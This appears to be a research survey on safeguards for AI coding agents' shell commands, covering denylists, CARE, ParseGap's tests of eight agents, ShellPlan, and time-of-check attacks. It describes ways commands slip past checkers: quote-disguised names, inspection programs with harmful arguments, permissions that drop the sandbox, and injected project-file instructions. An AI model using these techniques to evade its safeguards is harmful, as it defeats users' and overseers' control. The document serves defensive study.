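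To find out how common such gaps are, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, and changing permissions or ownership. A language model read each program's documentation and proposed ways to perform these operations with it. Chen and Lin's system then ran each proposal in a sandbox on a file containing a random marker and checked the result. A read counted as successful only if the marker appeared in the program's output. The model could try up to five times to repair a failed proposal.

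Of the denylists that blocked at least one way of performing an operation, 69.0% to 98.6% missed another way, depending on the operation. The test run in the sandbox makes false alarms unlikely, and the true shares may be higher because the model probably overlooked some programs.

The measure relies on Chen and Lin's assumption that if a list blocks one way of reading a file, its writer wants all ways blocked. That will sometimes be wrong, since a project may tolerate a risk in a program it needs every day. Their own data support this. Programs that can perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. Chen and Lin attribute the difference to people leaving useful programs off the list on purpose. Little-known programs were also more likely to be missing. But the gaps seldom came from obscure features. Programs whose short,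 popular help page mentions the operation were far more likely to get past a list than programs whose page does not.

Completing the lists would take a lot of work. On the test machine, which had a standard Debian Linux installation, a list needed an average of 217 more commands to block every way of reading a file and 54 more to block every way of deleting one. Installing another program can also create a new gap.

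Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list that Anthropic maintains. The list is built into Claude Code and names programs that can run arbitrary code. In one mode, Claude Code sends these programs to a language model even if the user's allowlist would approve them. The list left out a standard text-processing program that can start other programs.

### Different spellings of the same command

An attacker can also disguise a command that is on the list. Because Bash removes quotation marks, `grep` and `gr"ep"` start the same program, but a search for the word `grep` finds only the plain spelling. The attacker can instead split the name between variables, write it as character codes, or encode it in a form that another program decodes just before running it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2025-66032, a published defect that let rewritten commands get past Claude Code's check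 for read-only commands.

The usual countermeasure is *canonicalization*, in which the mediator rewrites different texts with the same meaning into one standard form and applies its rules to that form. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. Its normalizer searches a command for signs of disguise, including encoded characters, nested commands, unusual separators, and quotation marks that break up words. It then deletes quotation marks and unnecessary escape characters and fills in a few simple variables. It also rates the command from "none" to "high" based on the signs it found, and commands rated "medium" or "high" go to the user for approval.

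The rating covers some disguises that the rewriting does not undo, but the rewriting also loses information. Deleting the quotation marks turns `rm "old report.txt"` into `rm old report.txt`, which deletes different files. This does little harm if the rules only search for dangerous words, but a mediator enforcing a policy that protects particular files has to split the text into words before it removes the marks. The normalizer also replaces the variable that lists where Bash looks for programs with a fixed list of two folders, which may not match the machine's own.

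A rewriter can undo a disguise if the command's text contains the information needed to do so. For example, it can join the parts of a split name if they are on the same line, and it can decode a standard encoding. It cannot recover a name that Bash will take from an unread file or from the output of a program that hasn't run. It also cannot unwrap more layers than its limit allows, and without a limit an attacker could keep it running indefinitely.

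Better engineering cannot remove every such limit. Bash is a full programming language with conditions and loops, so a line can contain any computation followed by a forbidden command that runs only if the computation finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether the forbidden command will run could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Every mediator for full Bash must therefore sometimes give no answer or a wrong one, though agents mostly write much simpler commands.

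### Guessing, asking and refusing

When the mediator cannot resolve part of a command, it can act on a guess, ask someone, or refuse the command. Guessing keeps the agent working, but it is only as safe as the guesses are accurate, and an attacker can choose commands that the mediator will guess wrong.

Jing's mediator turns each command into a structured record with the program's name, the arguments, the files involved and the protected area each file belongs to. If the text contains a pipeline (in which one program's output feeds another), a nested command or certain kinds of grouping, the mediator marks the whole command as undecidable and blocks it. In a test with 65 command scripts, 25 had forbidden effects without the mediator and none did with it, and it blocked no harmless script. Jing also reports that the mediator judged all 61 cases in a fixed set correctly, but notes that rules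 can be tuned to pass such a set.

One of Jing's results suggests that relaxing cautious rules requires care. The mediator originally sent every command for which it could not identify a file to a person for review. This rule caught commands whose files the mediator had failed to identify, as well as the harmless commands without files that it seemed to cover. When Jing relaxed the rule, the mediator permitted one command whose file it had missed, instead of sending it for review.

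Asking a person for approval works only if they can judge the request and bother to do so. Chen and Lin cite data from Anthropic that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests, and they conclude that people approve without thinking. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. But users still see about fourteen requests for each one they refuse, which is unlikely to keep them attentive. There may also be nobody to ask. Jieyu Li found that one coding agent treats every request for confirmation as approved when it runs unattended.

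Refusing is the safest response to unresolved text, and it suits an unattended agent that can try again with a simpler command. However, it also blocks legitimate work that depends on features the mediator can't resolve. Few practical systems use the same response in every case.

### From text to a score

CARE, the mediator that Liu and colleagues built, combines all three responses. It rewrites each command and scores the evidence that the command is dangerous. It then allows commands with low scores, denies those with high scores, and consults a language model about some of those in between.

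CARE rewrites the command in one pass, without starting any other program. It unwraps commands that one shell passes to another, simplifies quotation marks and escapes, decodes common encodings up to a limit, and undoes simple tricks with variables. It keeps the original words alongside the rewritten ones so that later steps can examine both. A parser then works out the command's grammatical structure. If the parser fails and the text contains high-risk words, CARE denies the command.

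Otherwise CARE computes four numbers between 0 and 1.

| Evidence | How CARE computes it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Program, *m* | A value for the program's class, raised for risky arguments | 0 for reading, 0.40 for network transfers, 1.00 for destroying data, 0.35 for a program missing from CARE's list |
| Files, *f* | The value of the most sensitive file, given whether the command reads or writes | 0 inside the project, 0.10 for reading system settings, 0.70 for changing them, 0.85 for any use of stored credentials |
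| Known patterns, *p* | The strongest match among 139 rules, mostly from public catalogues of attack techniques | 0.75 for copying files to another machine |
| Structure, *t* | The most severe grammatical construct | 0.05 for an ordinary pipeline, 0.30 for a nested command, 1.00 for feeding output to a program that executes it |

Distinguishing reads from writes matters because the same file can be harmless to view and dangerous to change. The total is a weighted sum:

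*score = 0.3m + 0.3f + 0.3p + 0.1t*

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and sends anything in between to the model. Liu and colleagues give the example of copying a finished build to another machine, with *m* = 0.40, *p* = 0.75 and no other evidence. The score is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial, so the command goes to the model, which identifies it as ordinary work and allows it.

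With these weights, no single kind of evidence can reach 0.35. A command that reads stored credentials gets only 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 from the file evidence, although it may be very harmful. CARE therefore has extra rules for the middle band. It denies a command without sending it to the model if a catalogue rule matches strongly, if the program belongs to a high-risk class and scores at least 0.70, or if the command uses credentials or writes to a protected location. Only the remaining middle-band commands go to the model, which is instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt.

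CARE is less cautious at the low end of the scale. A program missing from its list gets 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so CARE allows it if nothing else about the command looks suspicious. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would do the reverse and block an unfamiliar program unless there was a reason to allow it.

### How well the score works

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 safe. CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous commands and 3 of the safe ones, a false-positive rate of 0.91%. They summarise this with the F1 score, which is high only if a mediator blocks most dangerous commands and most of its blocks are justified. With 53 dangerous commands missed, the calculation is:

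*F1 = 2 × 167 / (2 × 167 + 3 + 53) = 85.64%*

When the same language model judged every command by itself, it reached 73.09% and blocked 11.25% of the safe commands. CARE averaged 2.32 milliseconds per command, compared with about 46 for the model alone, because it consulted the model on only 23 of the 549 commands.

The version of CARE without the model blocks everything in the middle band. It caught the same 167 dangerous commands but blocked 6 safe ones instead of 3, for an F1 of 84.99%. It took 0.34 milliseconds. On this test, adding the model let through three more safe commands, all of them copies between machines. That difference could easily be chance.

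In another test, the model made CARE less effective at stopping attacks. Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 attack commands, then used an isolated container to run the ones that each mediator let through. Without any mediator, 74.83% of the commands succeeded. Static CARE reduced this to 37.33%, but full CARE only to 52.50%, because the judge approved commands that the static rules had flagged. The same model wrote and judged the attacks, which may have made the judge unusually lenient. Even so, someone who cares more about stopping attacks than about avoiding interruptions has reason to prefer the static version.

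When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for allowing a command from 0.15 to 0.10 in the static version, the share of dangerous commands blocked rose from 75.91% to 96.82%, and that of safe commands from 1.82% to 23.10%. An unlisted program with no other evidence scores 0.105 and a plain network transfer scores 0.12, so these two groups probably account for much of the increase. Harmless and dangerous commands within each group get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

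CARE did fairly well on disguised commands, catching 90.8% of a test set made by disguising each of 50 dangerous commands in five ways. It caught 98% of those wrapped in another shell but only 84% of those that used escapes or encodings. It also blocked 11.6% of the safe commands in this test. Its F1 of 88.62% was the best among methods that took less than 50 milliseconds, but Llama Guard 3, a general safety model from Meta, reached 91.70% at about 99 milliseconds. A set of 22 simple text patterns scored higher than CARE on a third test set, taken from a public archive of exploits (81.52% to 66.33%), because those exploits contain stock phrases that a word search finds easily.

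The proportion of dangerous commands in these tests is also far from that in normal use. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands were dangerous, then out of every 10,000 commands, CARE would block about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24, and block about 90 safe ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, even with a false-positive rate below 1%.

CARE evaluates each command without using any information about earlier ones. An attack that downloads a file, makes it executable and runs it in three separate commands can pass if each command looks acceptable. CARE also receives no information about the user's request, so it can't check whether an otherwise ordinary command is related to the task.

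### Comparing the verdict with the effects

The labels in Liu and colleagues' main test mark whether a command is dangerous. They don't show whether the mediator interpreted the command correctly, because a mediator can reach the right verdict through a false description. Jieyu Li's testing method, ParseGap, instead compares the verdict with what the command does.

ParseGap gives a command's text to a product's own unmodified checker and records whether the checker allows it. Separately, ParseGap runs the same text with Bash in an isolated container that has no network connection and starts from the same files each time. Monitors record every program that starts and every lasting change to files in the project folder and in selected folders outside it. ParseGap counts a violation if the checker allowed the command and the monitors recorded an effect that the policy forbids.

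The calculation includes only commands that actually produce a forbidden effect, so that failed attacks do not make a checker look better than it is. For example, a command with a syntax error does nothing, so blocking it prevents no harm. The monitors do not cover everything. Jieyu Li leaves out commands that only read private files, and the container has no network over which they could send data.

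Li assigns violations to three kinds of divergence, and a single violation can involve more than one:

- In a *parse divergence*, the checker and Bash divide the text into different commands or words, and the checker allows the command because of that difference.
- In a *utility divergence*, they agree on the commands and words, but a program does something forbidden because of its arguments, variables set on the same line, or a redirection.
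- In a *confinement divergence*, the checker's decision changes the sandbox, and the command does something that the sandbox the user had chosen would have prevented.

In this section's opening example, a parse divergence is a mistake about where the `grep` command begins and ends, and a utility divergence is a mistake about what `grep` does with its arguments. A better shell parser can fix only the parse divergence. A confinement divergence lies outside the description, because approving a command should not by itself remove a restriction on what the command can access.

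### Eight coding agents

Jieyu Li applied ParseGap to Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code. The main policy allowed a set of standard inspection programs and forbade changes to files. Across all tests, Li identified 17 separate causes of failure, of which 15 were defects and two were permissive default settings for unattended use.

Parsing quality varied widely. On 405 attack commands built by combining elements of shell grammar, five checkers allowed 4% or less and three allowed between 44% and 56%. Two products relied on the same open-source parser, which misread some multi-line input, treating a second command as part of the first. In another product, the checker correctly detected a nested command and required confirmation, but a later step let one of the user's permissions override that requirement.

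All eight checkers allowed some utility divergences, in which an approved inspection program changes a file or starts another program. Of Li's 55 test commands of this kind, the checkers allowed between 9 and 47. One checker had hand-written safeguards for 15 individual programs and still allowed 20 of the commands. Listing a program's dangerous arguments has the same weakness as listing dangerous commands, because the list has to be complete.

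When tested separately, one product's read-only sandbox prevented all lasting file changes in the same 55 cases. But when a command matched one of the user's permissions, the product ran it outside the sandbox, which happened in 39 of the 55 cases. A permission meant to save the user a prompt therefore also removed the protection that would have kept the checker's mistake from causing lasting file changes.

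Li also replayed 33 published attacks on coding agents, and each checker allowed between 2 and 21 of them. Fixing the product named in an advisory evidently does not protect other products.

Li ran the complete products with two language models to find out whether the failures matter outside isolated tests of the checker. In each of the 16 combinations, at least one command had a forbidden effect, and in 14 of them this happened despite rules meant to restrict the agent. Li asked the models directly to run the test commands, so these trials show that the effects are possible but do not measure how often a real attack would succeed. In a smaller experiment with two of the products, the instruction came from a project file that the agent read, and 12 of 18 trials produced the forbidden effect.

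The allow rates on the attack suites have a similar limitation. Li chose and constructed the commands to expose weaknesses, and also proposes a competing mediator, ShellPlan, which executes the approved description instead of the original text. The comparison with observed effects makes the individual violations hard to dispute, but a different selection of commands would give different percentages.

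To measure how often checkers stop commands unnecessarily, Li also tested them on ordinary commands, of which 161 were read-only and 316 were not. Four checkers stopped fewer than 4% of the read-only commands and allowed between 12 and 53 of the others. The two strictest stopped 17% and 23% of the read-only commands and allowed only 2 of the others. The checkers differed in accuracy as well as strictness. One stopped 18 read-only commands and allowed 18 of the others, while another stopped only 4 and allowed 12. But the more accurate of these two was also one of the three that did badly on shell grammar, where it allowed 56% of the attack commands. A checker's record on everyday commands is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle text written to mislead it.

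## Executing the approved description instead of the original text

All eight agents in Jieyu Li's study interpret a command twice. The checker parses the text and decides whether to approve the command based on that parse. If it approves, the harness passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. The shell can interpret the text differently, so an approved command can do things that were never checked.

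A better parser makes such differences rarer, but to eliminate them it would have to interpret every construct as Bash does, even as both programs change. The same flaw can mislead a person. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists a defect in OpenClaw in which the approval prompt showed text that did not match the command OpenClaw would execute. The fixed version ties the approval to the exact arguments.

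The alternative is to interpret the text only once. The mediator compiles it into a structured plan, checks the plan, and runs that same plan:

```
Two readings:   approve(parse(text)),  then  bash(text)
One reading:    plan = compile(text),  approve(plan),  then  run(plan)
```

If the mediator parses the original text incorrectly, it executes the incorrect description. The command may then do something the agent didn't intend, but the mediator has checked every program that it starts.

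### The form of a plan

Li's own mediator, ShellPlan, works this way. It accepts a strict subset of Bash and turns each command into a plan with the following grammar:

```
plan     is  command
         or  plan ;  plan     (run one, then the other)
         or  plan && plan     (run the second if the first succeeds)
         or  plan || plan     (run the second if the first fails)
         or  plan |  plan     (feed the first one's output to the second)

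command  is  (assignments, words, redirections)
```

The assignments are variables set for that one command. The first word names the program and must be literal text, so that ShellPlan can identify the program before it fills in any values. The other words may contain variables, file patterns and nested commands. A nested command is a smaller plan inside the larger one, and ShellPlan checks it the same way.

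The grammar has no loops, so ShellPlan never has to work out what an arbitrary Bash program would do. It escalates any text that does not fit the grammar, including text that uses some everyday features, such as `~` for the user's home folder and `cd` for changing the working directory.

### A pipeline from text to launch

Suppose the agent is already in the web shop's folder and wants the unfinished items in alphabetical order:

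```
grep -h TODO *.txt | sort
```

ShellPlan compiles this into two commands joined by a pipe:

```
command 1   assignments: none
            words: grep, -h, TODO, pattern(*.txt)
            redirections: none
command 2   assignments: none
            words: sort
            redirections: none
```

It first checks the plan as it stands. The policy has to permit both programs, and ShellPlan's specification for `grep` has to allow the option `-h`.

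ShellPlan then replaces the pattern with the matching file names, following Bash's rules, and gets `ideas.txt` and `orders.txt`. It checks the completed arguments again before starting the program, because the first check covered only the pattern and expansion can change what the arguments mean. For instance, an attacker who controls the project folder could add a file whose name begins with a hyphen, and many programs would treat that name as an option.

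ShellPlan also finds the program file, here `/usr/bin/grep`, and stops if it lies inside the project folder, where an attacker could have planted it. Finally, it starts each program through `execve`, the system call that launches a program with a list of separate arguments:

```
["grep", "-h", "TODO", "ideas.txt", "orders.txt"]
["sort"]
```

No shell receives the text, so nothing splits or expands the arguments after the check.

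Executing the approved description does not protect an agent from its own mistakes. ShellPlan follows Bash in splitting unquoted values at spaces, so a plan for `rm $f` would still contain the two names "old" and "report.txt". But a mediator that checks the completed arguments would find the protected file's name among them.

### Listing what each program may do

The mediator cannot tell from an exact list of arguments what the program will do with them. ShellPlan therefore has a *positive specification* for each of 20 core programs, which lists the permitted options, the values they take and the number of file names. Anything not on the list leads to escalation, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults. The specification for `sort`, for example, leaves out the options that name an output file or a helper program.

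The specification also has to divide the arguments as the program does. Some options take the next word as their value, and a mistake about which ones do can make a file name look like a value, or a value look like a file name. Li tested 1,213 options against the real programs. An early version differed from the programs on nine options, and the final version differed on none.

A few programs need additional checks. `sed` edits text as it passes through, but its scripts can also write files and start programs. ShellPlan runs `sed` in a built-in mode that rejects those commands. The version-control program Git can start other programs named in a project's settings, which the attacker controls in Li's threat model. ShellPlan reads these settings before each Git command and runs the command only if every setting is on a permitted list. It also refuses a pipeline in which another command could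 write a file while Git is running.

OpenClaw's documentation describes similar measures in a product already in use. A short list of text filters can run without approval if their arguments fit a profile, and OpenClaw passes those arguments as literal text, without expanding patterns or variables. When a user approves a script, the approval covers the exact arguments, the working directory, the environment and, where possible, a snapshot of the script file. If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one file that the approval applies to, it refuses to run the command.

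### Keeping the sandbox in force

ShellPlan never changes the restrictions that the operating system places on a process. If it admits a harmful command by mistake, the user's sandbox still applies.

Codex CLI uses the same rule to decide whether to ask the user about a command and whether to sandbox it. OpenAI's documentation, *Rules*, defines "allow" as running a matching command outside the sandbox without asking. Li considers the resulting loss of protection a defect, because the user in Li's tests had started Codex in read-only mode. OpenAI presents choosing which commands may run outside the sandbox as the purpose of the rules. The design is defensible for a user who understands this. But a rule matches only the beginning of a command, so someone who adds one to avoid prompts about a harmless program also lets every later use of that program run outside the sandbox, with whatever arguments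 follow.

Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex CLI, in place of Codex's own shell tool. Five test attacks that had worked against the ordinary product in read-only mode then had no effect. However, Codex runs Git at start-up to read the project's status, before the model has done anything. In an untrusted project, this call started a program named in the project's settings. ShellPlan could not prevent this because the call never passed through it.

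### What the theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The first, *single interpretation*, covers what ShellPlan itself does. If it rejects a command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its redirected files. If it admits the command, every process it starts is either a program in the plan that has passed all the checks or one of a few fixed, read-only queries, such as the one for Git's settings. No part of the text reaches a shell. The proof begins with single commands, which can start only after their checks, and extends to larger plans, which only run smaller plans for which the claim already holds.

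The second theorem, *effect containment*, covers what `grep` does once it is running, which the first does not. It applies only if every program in the plan has a specification. The plan can then write only to permitted redirection targets, temporary files made by `sort`, and an index that Git refreshes when it reports a project's status. The only additional programs that can start are helpers chosen by trusted settings.

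Effect containment depends on two assumptions:

- The inherited environment variables are trustworthy, and so are the programs and settings outside the project folder.
- Each specified program does only what its specification implies when it receives permitted arguments.

The second assumption concerns other people's software, so Li can test it but not prove it. Li tried each of 85 permitted Git settings with nine subcommands, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program.

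A proof about a model also does not rule out errors in the code. Li's reviews of two earlier versions of ShellPlan found 14 separate causes of security failures, including ways to write outside the project through a second name for the same file. Against the final version, 21 new attacks that produced forbidden effects under Bash all failed. One gap remained because ShellPlan did not recognise a specially prepared folder as Git data and allowed writes to it.

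The second theorem does not cover test runners and build tools such as `make`, because they execute the project's own code. When Li permitted pytest on recorded agent sessions, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted had effects the read-only policy forbade, and pytest caused all of them. ShellPlan flags such programs as unspecified but can't describe their effects in advance. The guarantee also does not cover disclosure, because Li's threat model leaves out permitted commands that read private files.

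### Attacks stopped and work lost

ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack commands, each of which produced a forbidden effect when Bash ran it. That total is the sum of six test suites, including any duplicates between them, and Li designed both the suites and the mediator. Li also ran ShellPlan on the ordinary commands used to compare the agents' checkers. It stopped 12 of the 161 read-only commands (7.45%) and admitted none of the other 316. The two strictest checkers each stopped more than twice as many read-only commands and admitted 2 of the others.

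ShellPlan is much less suited to editing. Under a policy that allowed changes inside the project, it permitted only 2 of 20 ordinary changes made through the shell, or 4 with a broader set of programs. An agent using it would need a separate tool for most edits.

Li then had ten models carry out complete tasks. Each model received nine attack tasks and ten ordinary ones. Six of the ordinary tasks were standard development work, and the other four called for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Escalated commands failed because nobody was available to approve them, but the model could try another way.

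| Mediator | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 of 90 | 84 of 100 | 2.11 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.28 ms |

Zero successes in 90 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%, the upper end of Li's 95% confidence interval.

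The loss of 19 ordinary tasks fell mainly on the smaller models. Li's totals give the following breakdown:

| Models | Standard tasks, no mediator | Standard tasks, ShellPlan | Unsupported features, no mediator | Unsupported features, ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

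In the unsupported-feature tasks, all 40 first commands led to escalation. The frontier models usually recovered by rewriting the command or using a different tool. The smaller models usually did not, which accounts for 11 of the 19 lost tasks. The smaller models also lost four standard tasks, few enough that chance could explain the difference. How much a strict grammar hurts performance therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from a refusal, and it is a serious drawback for people running small models.

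### Why one set of real sessions scored zero

Tasks written for a benchmark may not involve the same commands that agents use in practice. Li therefore fixed the method of analysis in advance and replayed the commands from 60 recorded sessions in which agents had worked on real software projects. Forty-eight sessions were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and 12 came from the open-source agent OpenHands.

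ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps in the SWE-bench sessions, or 75.2%. Codex CLI's checker admitted 73.0% of the same steps. In the OpenHands sessions, ShellPlan admitted 0 of 108.

ShellPlan escalated all 345 commands in the OpenHands sessions because each began by changing to the project's folder with `cd`, although the commands were no more dangerous than usual. ShellPlan's compiler does not track changes to the working directory. Li suggests adding this tracking and a specification for `nl`, a program that numbers lines. Together, `cd` and `nl` caused 198 of the 221 escalations of read-only steps in the two sets. A harness could also pass the folder to the mediator as a separate field, so the agent would not need `cd`.

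Replacing Bash also risks changing the results of commands. ShellPlan and Bash produced identical results for all 343 admitted commands that Li compared on the SWE-bench projects. In a separate collection of 1,523 Bash commands, ShellPlan admitted 434 and misinterpreted one. It failed to pass a pipeline's input to a nested command, so the command printed an incomplete line. The error did no other harm, but an agent that relied on the output could have drawn a wrong conclusion.

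### When a path changes after the check

A plan fixes the name of a file, but not what the name refers to. Suppose the user allows changes only inside the project, and an approved plan writes its output to `lists/todo.md`. After the check, another process replaces the `lists` folder with a *symbolic link*, an entry that redirects to another location, in this case a folder outside the project. The plan has not changed, but its output now goes to that outside folder.

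Security researchers call the delay between checking something and using it a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to agents, which also leave time between checks and actions and lack the traditional ways to combine the two in one indivisible step.

For output files, ShellPlan repeats the check as part of opening the file:

1. It works out the path's location again and compares it with the approved one.
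2. Starting from the project folder, it opens each folder along the path in turn, refuses symbolic links, and compares the folder's identity numbers with those recorded earlier.
3. It opens the file without emptying it and confirms that it is an ordinary file with only one name. A second name could mean that the same file also appears outside the project.
4. Only then does it empty the file and let the command write.

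The order matters because an open file stays the same file even if someone later changes the path. ShellPlan therefore does its last check on the file it will actually write.

Li tested this with 1,000 attempted writes while another process kept switching a path between a real folder and a link pointing outside the project. No write landed outside the project, but 741 attempts ended in errors that ShellPlan did not handle, because the folder disappeared during the check. Another 145 returned ordinary path errors, 83 wrote inside the project, 16 led to escalation and 15 failed the renewed check at opening. The renewed check clearly made the difference only in those 15 attempts, so the test is weaker evidence for it than the total of 1,000 suggests.

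The method works only for files that ShellPlan opens itself. A program such as `grep` itself opens the files named in its arguments, after ShellPlan has finished checking. ShellPlan's specifications limit the damage, since a specified program may read the files named in its arguments but not write to them.

The gap between checking an action and running it is longer when a person has to approve the action. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested what happens when someone changes a script after it is approved but before it runs. The first version of the mediator recorded only what the agent had requested, and in two of seven trials the altered script deleted a decoy file. Jing then had the mediator store a digest, a short value computed from the script's contents, and compute it again before running the script. In a benchmark of 31 attacks on approvals, this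 raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing also made each approval valid for one use, because an earlier version had let an agent reuse an old one.

Web pages can also change after approval. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser-agent system that reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit, rather than from the page's labels or the model's summary. The browser shows these values outside the page and compares them with the action again as it sends the request. Across five models and 24 scenarios, the attack success rate fell from at least 68% to zero, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks.

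### Judging typed actions

Qishuai Jing's *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* divides the mediator's work between two components. A *realiser* translates the command into a structured record called the typed action, and the *gate* evaluates this record without parsing shell text. An agent can also skip the realiser by submitting a typed request with an operation from a fixed list, absolute paths and typed arguments.

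The gate's rules apply to the files and programs that the names resolve to. The gate follows symbolic links before deciding which area a file is in, and it can recognise a renamed copy of a program from a digest of its contents. If the agent has declared which files it intends to affect, the gate compares the declaration with the files in the action. Each approval is a single-use credential tied to the operation, the full list of arguments and the identity numbers of the files, so it does not match a different file placed under the same name.

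Typed requests suit a developer who controls the agent, while ShellPlan accepts the shell commands that existing agents already write.

Jing's results also show that typed records do not end disagreements about meaning. At one stage, two components producing the records used the same field differently, so the gate gave opposite verdicts on one request depending on how it arrived. A more dangerous error was in the realiser, which passed on an empty list of arguments when it failed to parse a broken command, so the gate had nothing to reject. Jing changed the realiser to report the failure, which makes the gate refuse the command.

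Even after the gate approves a script, the shell may still interpret the original text separately. In Jing's test with 65 scripts, the gate checked a translation of each script, and Bash ran the original if the gate did not flag a problem. ShellPlan's first theorem would not apply to this arrangement.

Jing also ran the scripts with the gate replaced by an equivalent policy in AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts which files a program can reach. Eight of the 25 forbidden effects that the gate had prevented then occurred, partly because a rule that lets a program write in a folder also lets it destroy the folder's contents. In Jing's earlier Windows benchmark, however, the gate was the weaker of the two. Adding a sandbox, whose behaviour Jing partly simulated, reduced the success rate of disguised attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. Because the gate and the sandbox miss different attacks, it is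 useful to keep the sandbox running after the gate has approved a command.

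## Checking that the program receives the call the agent wrote

On a Windows machine, an agent sends this command to its PowerShell tool:

```
node -e 'console.log("test")'
```

An agent might write the command `node -e 'console.log("test")'`. Node is a program that runs JavaScript, and `-e` tells it to run the code in the next argument. The command is correct and should print "test". But if the tool uses Windows PowerShell 5.1, PowerShell removes the double quotation marks and Node receives `console.log(test)`. Without them, `test` is the name of a variable that doesn't exist, so Node stops with an error. If the code had been `console.log("1"+"1")`, Node would have printed 2 instead of 11, with no error.

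Other software altered the code after the check, so even a mediator that parsed the command perfectly would have a false description. The model made no mistake, and no attacker was involved. ShellPlan's direct launch avoids this problem, but most harnesses pass the text through several pieces of software first.

### What counts as a change

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang et al.) uses the term *intent-execution correspondence* to mean that the executed action matches the action the model's call denotes. The tool description given to the model determines what the call denotes, so a command sent to a tool described as running Bash has its Bash meaning. For a shell command, the action consists of the program, its arguments in order, operators such as `&&`, the working directory, the relevant environment variables and the input. For a typed tool, it consists of the argument values.

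This definition treats the call itself as the intent, even if the model misunderstood the user or wrote a bad command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) uses a similar term, *intent-execution gap*, for any mismatch between what the model intends and what the harness executes. The first definition is narrower and easier to test, because it relies on the recorded call rather than the model's intention, which is not recorded.

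Write *a* for the action that the call denotes, and *rᵢ* for the action that the receiver at hop *i* gets when it parses its input. The call corresponds if *rᵢ = a* at every hop. Otherwise, the *first divergence* is the smallest *i* for which *rᵢ ≠ a*. The Node command passes through the five hops as follows:

| Hop | What happens | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool serialization | The call reaches the harness as structured data | The command as written |
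| 2. Host wrapper | The harness starts PowerShell and gives it the command | The command as written |
| 3. Shell parse | PowerShell divides the command into a program and arguments | `node`, `-e`, `console.log("test")` |
| 4. Process interface | PowerShell joins the arguments into one line, and Node's start-up code splits the line again | `-e`, `console.log(test)` |
| 5. Target parser | Node parses the argument as JavaScript | A reference to a variable named `test` |

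The first divergence is at hop 4. Windows gives a new program a single line of text, whereas Linux gives it a list of separate arguments. When PowerShell 5.1 builds that line, it doesn't mark the inner quotation marks as part of the value, so Node's start-up code treats them as delimiters and removes them.

### Four ways to change a call

Yang and colleagues identify four mechanisms:

- In *quote consumption*, software parses the text a second time and removes quotation marks that belonged to a value, as in the Node example.
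- In *re-expansion*, a receiver replaces text that it should have taken literally. An interactive Bash session, for instance, can replace an exclamation mark and the word after it with an earlier command.
- In *truncation*, part of the text is missing on arrival. The Windows shell `cmd.exe` ends a command at the first line break. Git Bash, which runs Bash on Windows, cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 characters. It also merges pairs of backslashes, which the classification puts under the same heading.
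- In an *arity change*, the program receives the wrong number of arguments, because a hop split a value at a space or dropped an empty one.

An arity change can therefore do the same damage as the unquoted `rm $f`, even if the model put the quotation marks in correctly.

Typed tools can change values too. Yang and colleagues tested 22 MCP servers, and 10 of them changed at least one call. On Windows, when given the file name `a:b`, one file-system server writes hidden data attached to the file `a`. It reports success, and its description doesn't mention this behaviour. A policy that protects `a` by name could therefore allow a write to it.

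Agents that operate a graphical desktop have similar problems. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a desktop application that records the keyboard and mouse input it receives, and compared that record with the input they had requested. In a common setup, 11 of 94 supported cases failed. For example, a request to type `<` produced `>`, and a request to type the name of a shell variable produced the variable's value. All 94 cases passed after they corrected the input software. They also tested complete harnesses, and one turned a model's correct instruction to scroll down into a large scroll up.

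### Observing a hop without running the command

Yang and colleagues use a *witness*, which reports what a hop received without executing anything, because rerunning a recorded command might delete files or send a message a second time. The harness starts the shell in its usual way, and the witness replaces whatever would have run the command.

Bash makes this easy because the environment variable `BASH_ENV` can name a file for Bash to run before a command. The witness is a file of this kind that reports the command text Bash received and prevents Bash from running it. The text has already passed through the harness's wrapper, so the report includes any errors the wrapper introduced. At the process interface, a small program runs in place of the real one and records the arguments it receives.

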